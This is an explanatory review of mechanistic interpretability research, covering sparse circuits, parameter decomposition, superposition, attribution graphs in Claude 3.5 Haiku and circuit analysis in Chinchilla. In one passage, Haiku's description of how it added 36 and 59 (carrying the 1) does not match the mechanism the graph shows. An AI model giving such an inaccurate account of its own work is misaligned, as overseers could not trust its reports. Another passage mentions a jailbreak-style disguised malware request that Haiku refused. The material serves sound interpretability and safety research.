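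One of the resulting circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections play no part in this behaviour. Some, but not all, of the components have the same meaning throughout the training text.

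A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 after ten tokens and a flat list with one has 0.1, so only the nested list exceeds the threshold. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause errors. The complete model did make these errors, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

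*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that researchers can also explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. The early results were promising, but this approach again uses a second network to explain the first.

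### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition works on the weights of an existing model. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction of output, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms that use overlapping directions. The subcomponents and a remainder term sum exactly to the original matrix.

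The method looks for subcomponents of which only a few matter at any one token. A separate network predicts how important each one is. Training tests these predictions by wholly or partly removing the subcomponents rated unimportant, in many combinations, including ones chosen to cause as much damage as possible. Testing many combinations is necessary because effects can cancel. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3.

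Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Many had clear interpretations, and some in the attention layers spanned several heads. The researchers also used the decomposition to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

But the decomposition is only approximate. When the model used just the subcomponents marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. This is similar to the figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder, but here the replacement covers nearly the whole model instead of one layer. Harsher tests produced larger errors. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83. With 160 steps it reached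 25, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues note that perfect resistance to such attacks would not be desirable.

The decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss when each method used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, but the decomposition still did better on tests it had not been trained for.

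### Whether superposition is in the neurons or the residual stream

Cammarata and the advocates of learned features may both be right, about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that a well-trained model without much spare capacity does have superposition in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors gives four reasons:

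- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors in the neurons would probably cost more than it saved.
- Parameter decomposition finds fewer subcomponents in MLP layers than there are neurons.

The model that Bushnaq, Linsefors and colleagues decomposed illustrates the second and fourth reasons. Its four MLP layers have 12,288 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. The stream also has to represent any of about 50,000 tokens. But the 9,972 subcomponents in use, even counting those in the attention layers, are fewer than the MLP neurons.

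That count could be too low. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 separate mechanisms share layers of only 21 neurons. The mechanisms fall into groups of eight, and each group can merge into a single subcomponent that the basic method would not split. They added a penalty to discourage these mergers, but still saw signs that some subcomponents carried out two unrelated computations.

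The evidence that trained networks compute more functions than they have neurons has also weakened. A small network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this success to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the network's training targets, and the advantage disappeared without that mixing.

If Linsefors is right, neurons are suitable parts for a circuit, but the connections between them are still hard to interpret. All the neurons communicate through the crowded residual stream, where overlapping directions can produce large weights between unrelated parts. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this problem.

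### Evidence that could decide between them

A clear example of superposition in neurons would be a set of mixed neurons from which a later neuron recovers one of the stored features. Researchers could test a candidate by removing only the car signal from a set of dog neurons. If a later car detector then failed while the dog detectors kept working, the dog neurons had been storing the car feature. One example would show that this happens, but researchers would have to search many neurons and models to learn how common it is.

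The 90% estimate needs a different test, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study. The study would be most convincing if the researchers decided in advance what counts as one job and included weak activations and both poles. Raters should also see learned features and random directions alongside the neurons, without knowing which are which. People and language models can find a plausible theme in many collections of text, so the neurons would have to do clearly better than the random directions.

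For circuits, it matters even more which parts help researchers predict what a model will do. A fair comparison would build separate circuits from neurons, learned features and weight subcomponents in the same model, each with the same number of parts, and use each circuit to predict the effects of new prompts and edits. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists is an example of such a test. Predictions based on learned features should also hold when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different size or penalty.

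Linsefors's view would become less likely if a decomposition of a larger model found many more independent mechanisms in an MLP layer than the layer has neurons. Finding no more mechanisms than neurons would support the view only if the method could reliably separate mechanisms that share neurons.

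## Tracing circuits through a large language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuits made of learned features for individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests much of it on a smaller research model with 18 layers. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows which features influenced which others and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku.

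### Replacing the MLP layers

To trace influences past the nonlinear function in MLP layers, Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP layers with transcoder features. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single layer. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $a^k$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is

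$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

Cross-layer transcoders make the circuits shorter. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, and ordinary transcoders need a separate feature for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

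The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

When Ameisen and colleagues substituted the features for all the MLP layers of the small 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error. Errors build up because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

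### Matching the original on one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to how the original works. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.
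3. They fix each head's attention shares, and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to normalise it, at the values from the original run.

The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match even if the features are bad, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

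The third step makes the influence of one feature on another linear. With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is addition and multiplication by constants. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The target's total input is the sum of these influences, and the target is active if the total exceeds its threshold.

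In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 2. It receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.4 from an error term. The total is 3.9, so the feature is active. Without the input from the Texas feature, the total would be 1.9 and the "Austin" feature would be inactive.

The graph includes the error terms as nodes, along with the features, the prompt tokens and the output logits. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so they cannot be traced back any further. For example, Haiku refused a request for malicious software when the request was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. This probably happened because such text is unlike the transcoder's training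 data.

Fixing the attention shares also has a drawback. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), one of several later studies to build on the method, notes that the calculated influences are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on where heads attend.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every influence and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence between each pair of nodes, over paths of any length, is

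$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose a Texas feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 0.6 of the input to the "Austin" logit. The Texas feature's influence along this path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it also has a direct edge to the logit with a weight of 0.1, its total influence is 0.4. Because the calculation uses absolute values, it also keeps features that lower the answer's logit.

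The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, 55 nodes were left.

The researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Grouping is also necessary because the transcoder splits concepts into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed, so the final diagrams involve a good deal of judgement.

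### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised an association between the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas, Texas and the word "capital". They also found "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general, and "say Austin" features, which promote "Austin" in particular. In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then promote "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also have direct edges to the "say Austin" features, so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

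These labels simplify the features. For example, one of the Texas features is most active in text about law and government in Texas. That detail matters little for this prompt but could matter for another.

A graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself, using features they had already labelled and grouped. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed. Haiku then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely intact. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with words that were not capitals.

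Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with features for California and Sacramento. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Haiku must be able to use the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce the answer Sacramento. In the earlier test, the answer also depended on "say a capital", which is evidence against the California features promoting Sacramento merely as a word associated with the state. The swap also worked for other places, although those that were not US states needed stronger activation. The neuron circuit for Llama 3.1 8B described in the previous section also has a Texas step, which suggests that the step is not an artefact of transcoders. None of these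 tests measures how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer.

### A rhyme and a sum

In another case, Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" by writing a line that ended with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there produced a line that ended with "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line by promoting "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

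To see whether this held more widely, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases and usually wrote a sensible line leading up to it. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the word.

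Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the result, with features for sums near 92. Another computes the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

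The features for pairs of digits are necessary because of how a feature combines its inputs. Its total input from two numbers is a sum, $z(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$, and therefore

$$z(1,4) + z(2,3) = z(1,3) + z(2,4).$$

A feature that adds a contribution from each number, and is active when the total exceeds a threshold, cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals add up to more than twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature is active for a sum that isn't 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step.

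Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for the 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of the answer's size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when the features for the 9 were suppressed, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not mention addition. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, it helps Haiku predict a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the same mechanism works in different contexts.

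Each graph still describes only one calculation. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. In a review by researchers from several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare attribution graphs to records of a program running once. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the clock method for modular addition. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for combinations of digits. The review explains that training a transcoder preserves the information in the activations but not their geometry, so it can break a continuous structure into separate features.

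### How far to trust the substitute

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common those mechanisms are.

A graph can also look convincing but be wrong, because its features may produce the original model's activations through different steps. This may happen when the cross-layer transcoder processes "Copenhagen". With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph leaves out these steps.

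Ameisen and colleagues measured this risk by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew over further layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The graphs are therefore fairly good for ranking influences but less reliable for measuring their exact size or tracing long chains of steps.

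The interventions in the case studies are not fully independent of the graphs. The researchers applied each change over a range of layers and fixed the MLP outputs in that range at the values set by the change, so the effects on other features within the range automatically agree with the graph. They also usually chose the range with the largest effect and kept the attention patterns fixed. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to Sacramento.

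Later work suggests that transcoders can imitate each MLP layer well and still be a poor substitute when they replace the layers together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that models with transcoders in place of their MLP layers had output probabilities further from the original model's than models that kept a sparse set of neurons, even when the transcoders reproduced MLP outputs about as accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons, but their neuron baseline was a simple one that set all activations below a threshold to zero.

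Finally, the graphs show only active features, although an answer can also depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. They were therefore missing from the graph for a question about Michael Jordan, and researchers found them by comparing it with a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without a second prompt to compare, they would have had to search millions of inactive features.

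### Tracing attention

An attribution graph built with attention patterns held fixed can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Suppose Haiku is asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and picks option B, 1945. The original graph shows little more than that the model answered "B" because a "B" appeared in the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues added the missing part by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as described earlier for "Aunt Sally". They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed these features at option B and activated them at another option, the model's answer changed to match.

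Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear sign that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads help to check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

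To assign edges to heads, Kamath and colleagues had to give up transcoders for these graphs. The number of routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, because at each layer the information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With five layers of 12 heads, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes, not counting the different positions they could pass through. The researchers instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But this makes influences through MLP layers nonlinear, and the graphs may be even more specific to a single prompt. Error nodes also remained a problem, and prevented the researchers from finding out how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

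In February 2026, the research team OpenMOSS, which maintains the software *Llamascopium*, introduced a replacement for attention layers as well as MLP layers. It breaks attention into its own set of sparse features, which appear as nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring features, can draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and list the pairs of features that explain where each attention feature attends. Replacing attention removes the need to treat it as given, although the new features are another imitation and could differ from the original layers.

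### Graphs of open models

Anthropic released tools in May 2025 that let other researchers trace circuits in open models, and at least two other groups wrote their own versions. Goodfire tried the method on GPT-2's ability to compare years, for which researchers had already found a circuit. According to the joint review, these replications reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense but had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret. Most of the replications used small models, whose behaviour gives researchers less to discover than Haiku's.

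Training the features takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take around 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, trained one for the billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight such chips.

On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the library's graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The score is a useful sign of how complete a graph is, but it does not always improve when the replacement model does. In the joint review, researchers further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's output. This lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replacement model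 and the original from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Why a description for every prompt is harder

Transcoders seem to avoid the need to draw a new graph for each prompt. Part of one feature's influence on another passes directly through the residual stream, and its strength depends only on fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight, as Elhage and colleagues did for links between distant layers. In principle, one could list all the virtual weights and read the model's circuits from them.

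Circuits are difficult to trace because features share a crowded residual stream, where overlapping directions can connect unrelated features. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives avoiding them as the main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt leaves out inactive features, which removes most of the meaningless connections.

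Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. But the filter misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so an important connection gets a score of zero.

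In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million. They scored weights in two ways.

A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

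$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\bigr],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training text. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative value means that it harms them.

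A large weight can have a very small effect. If a weight adds $c$ to the logit of a single token with probability $q$, the expression inside the average, including the factor of one half, is $\tfrac{1}{2}c^2 q(1-q)$. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives about 0.00045. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

Something similar happens when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight therefore always makes the prediction worse, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and the correct "E" second.

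A weight's size can sometimes be informative. For example, sensible connections were among the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text. Across the whole model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were mixed.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only about as many weights as the original model has parameters, predictions became much worse.

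Better scores would probably not solve this. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights in a one-layer model. Measuring helpfulness also takes too much computation for large models. They suspect that researchers need different parts more than a better filter. For example, if the model treats tokens according to their language or part of speech, a few connections between such categories could replace many connections between individual tokens.

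## How far circuit analysis reaches in large models

Most published circuits explain one behaviour, often in a small model. The ambitious goal of mechanistic interpretability is to explain whole large models in this way. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared the task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped such explanations would help people anticipate safety problems that nobody had seen yet.

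The case for thinking this goal achievable has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour divides into circuits that people can understand separately.
2. Researchers can find these circuits at a bearable cost.
3. Together, the circuits cover enough of what the model does.
4. Researchers can check that the explanations are right.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because a circuit can be real but take too much work to find, and a thousand easily found circuits could still leave out most of what a model does.

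### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, when much circuit research used models like GPT-2 small. They studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads. They gave it questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on subjects from biology to accounting. Each prompt listed four answers labelled A to D and ended just before the letter the model had to give.

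To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to know which answer is right and then find the matching letter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla seemed to lack the second ability. It scored 26% when it had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the large model finds the letter, using six topics on which it did particularly well.

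The researchers first calculated how much each component's output directly raised the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Because the final residual stream is a sum, one run of the model gives this number for every component. Across 128 prompts, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers provided 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of all 45 components from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

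The heads fell into four rough groups:

| Group | Where the heads attend from the final token | What they seem to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the right answer | Raise the logit of that letter |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally | Not established |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label, whichever answer is right | Most cannot pick the right answer on their own |
| Amplification | The last few tokens | Perhaps strengthen information that is already there |

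The correct letter heads have to find the right label, but the position of "B" cannot record whether answer B is correct, because "B" comes before the answer's text in the prompt and information in this kind of model only flows forward. Lieberum and colleagues found earlier heads, which they called content gatherers, that attend from the final token to the text of the right answer. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries, an example of Q-composition.

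The researchers then asked what the queries and keys represent. After subtracting the averages, they could reduce each correct letter head's queries and keys to three directions without harming its performance. The keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right letter. Four points always fit into three dimensions, so one would expect roughly this arrangement in any head that only has to tell four labels apart. The arrangement doesn't show whether the head recognises the letter "B" or the second item in a list.

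To find out, they changed the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the simplified heads |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly |

The three directions therefore seem to combine general information about position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads in seven lines of pseudocode, but its variable names are only approximately correct. The pseudocode would not reliably predict what the heads do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

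The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the model respond, and nobody had a satisfying explanation. Most of the circuit before the final heads also remained unknown. The study showed that methods from small models could locate important components in a model hundreds of times larger, but working out what those components represent was much harder, even for the last step of one question format.

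### Whether behaviour divides into circuits

Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla is evidence that a small share of a large model's attention heads can carry out most of a particular step. But they chose the task partly because it contains a simple algorithm, so the study provides little evidence about behaviours that don't contain one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that such cases are typical. They describe AI models as complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of parts. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Models often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, from which Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that individual components reveal less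 than their organisation does. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

The analogies show that a detailed account of the parts is often a poor way to predict a whole system, but the system may still have separable mechanisms. Biologists can trace a reflex through particular neurons without explaining a personality that way. The evidence from removing layers is also ambiguous, because backup heads can keep a model working when parts are removed, and Wang and colleagues found those heads by studying a circuit.

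Factual recall seems to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many of them before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was still interpretable. A behaviour of this kind could have a circuit that people understand, although the circuit would have many parts.

It also remains unclear what counts as one circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, at first treated this as a detail to formalise later, but came to see it as the main problem. For example, searches for copying circuits in Pythia on similar data returned different edges that worked equally well. Without an agreed way to draw circuit boundaries, a claim that a model "divides into circuits" is hard to test.

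### Scaling the computation and the interpretation

The computation has scaled well to very large models since 2023. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and released two of them in *Under the hood of a reasoning model*. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* described the engineering needed to apply such tools to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Cammarata reports that neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, are about as easy to understand as those in Qwen3-32B.

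These results concern activations, features and neurons, which circuits are made from. They show that a model's size no longer prevents researchers from studying its internals, but they don't measure how many of its behaviours researchers have explained.

Human interpretation has been the slower part. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve detectors in one layer of a vision model. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the Chinchilla study also took months of intensive effort, and Lieberum and colleagues called such work very labour-intensive and wanted more of it automated. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. At one minute per feature, one person would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work, to label them all before connecting any into a circuit.

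AI agents change this part of the work most. One test of the neuron descriptions that agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones that a judge model predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. This test is more demanding than telling activating text from random text, because the judge had to predict the neuron's behaviour token by token.

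In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick out neurons that respond to harmful text or that could steer a model. Their results, along with learned searches such as MechRL, suggest that machines can do much of the routine work of finding and labelling parts.

A fluent description can be wrong, so it needs testing, and testing a whole circuit is more involved than testing a single neuron. Even if a million descriptions were all correct, nobody could read them all. If agents write the explanations, test them and summarise the results, people may end up trusting an account of the model that they can check only in samples.

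### How much the circuits cover

Coverage can mean the share of prompts that researchers can explain, the share of the computation they can explain on a given prompt, or the share of the model's abilities they can explain. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with attribution graphs, and even on those prompts the graphs captured a small part of the computation. Nobody has a good estimate of the third share, because nobody has a list of everything a large model can do.

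In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggest a reason coverage is hard to extend. They think networks contain some legible structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. On this view, interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure and made little progress on the rest.

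An invented example shows how much a long tail matters. Suppose a model has a million mechanisms, and the one ranked $n$-th is $1/n$ times as important as the first. The thousand most important ones then account for

$$\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{1{,}000} 1/n}{\sum_{n=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} 1/n} \approx \frac{7.49}{14.39} \approx 52\%$$

of the total. Reaching 90% would take about 237,000 mechanisms. Real models may have a shorter or a longer tail, but with any tail like this one, early progress is a poor guide to the cost of finishing.

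Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence for a tail. When researchers make the autoencoders larger, new concepts emerge from what was previously reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues take this to mean that the error is not just interference between features. The replication by inneratom-ai provides similar evidence from neurons, since larger models needed more neurons for each token.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to hold in mind would leave out what matters most, the edge cases. The model needs terabytes of weights to handle these cases, and they are often where the risks are. They add that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that behaved the same way.

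This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against circuits, because each behaviour could have a short explanation even if the full collection were very long. But the collection would have to include the edge cases, which again raises the questions of how much work it would take and who would read it. For safety, it may be enough to explain a few behaviours thoroughly, such as deception, if researchers can tell in advance where the relevant mechanisms are.

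### Whether explanations hold on unusual inputs

An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on the odd prompts where problems tend to appear. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this question about the neuron descriptions from Goodfire. The post suggests testing them on several kinds of text:

- patterns the model has never met and has to learn from the prompt
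- gibberish, and rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it reveals more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

The worry has precedents. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 paper on BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly followed a clear pattern. In a different dataset, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. Similarly, Chinchilla's correct letter heads stopped contributing when letters were replaced with numbers.

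*The limited upside of interpretability* objects more generally that the interaction between a capable AI agent and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens is to let it run. Detailed knowledge of the agent's internals would then help little, though coarser models might still make reliable predictions about some things, but only some, in new situations. The objection is strongest for long chains of events. Many safety questions are narrower, such as whether a model will treat a certain kind of request as a test, and understanding the mechanism may be enough to answer them without predicting everything that follows.

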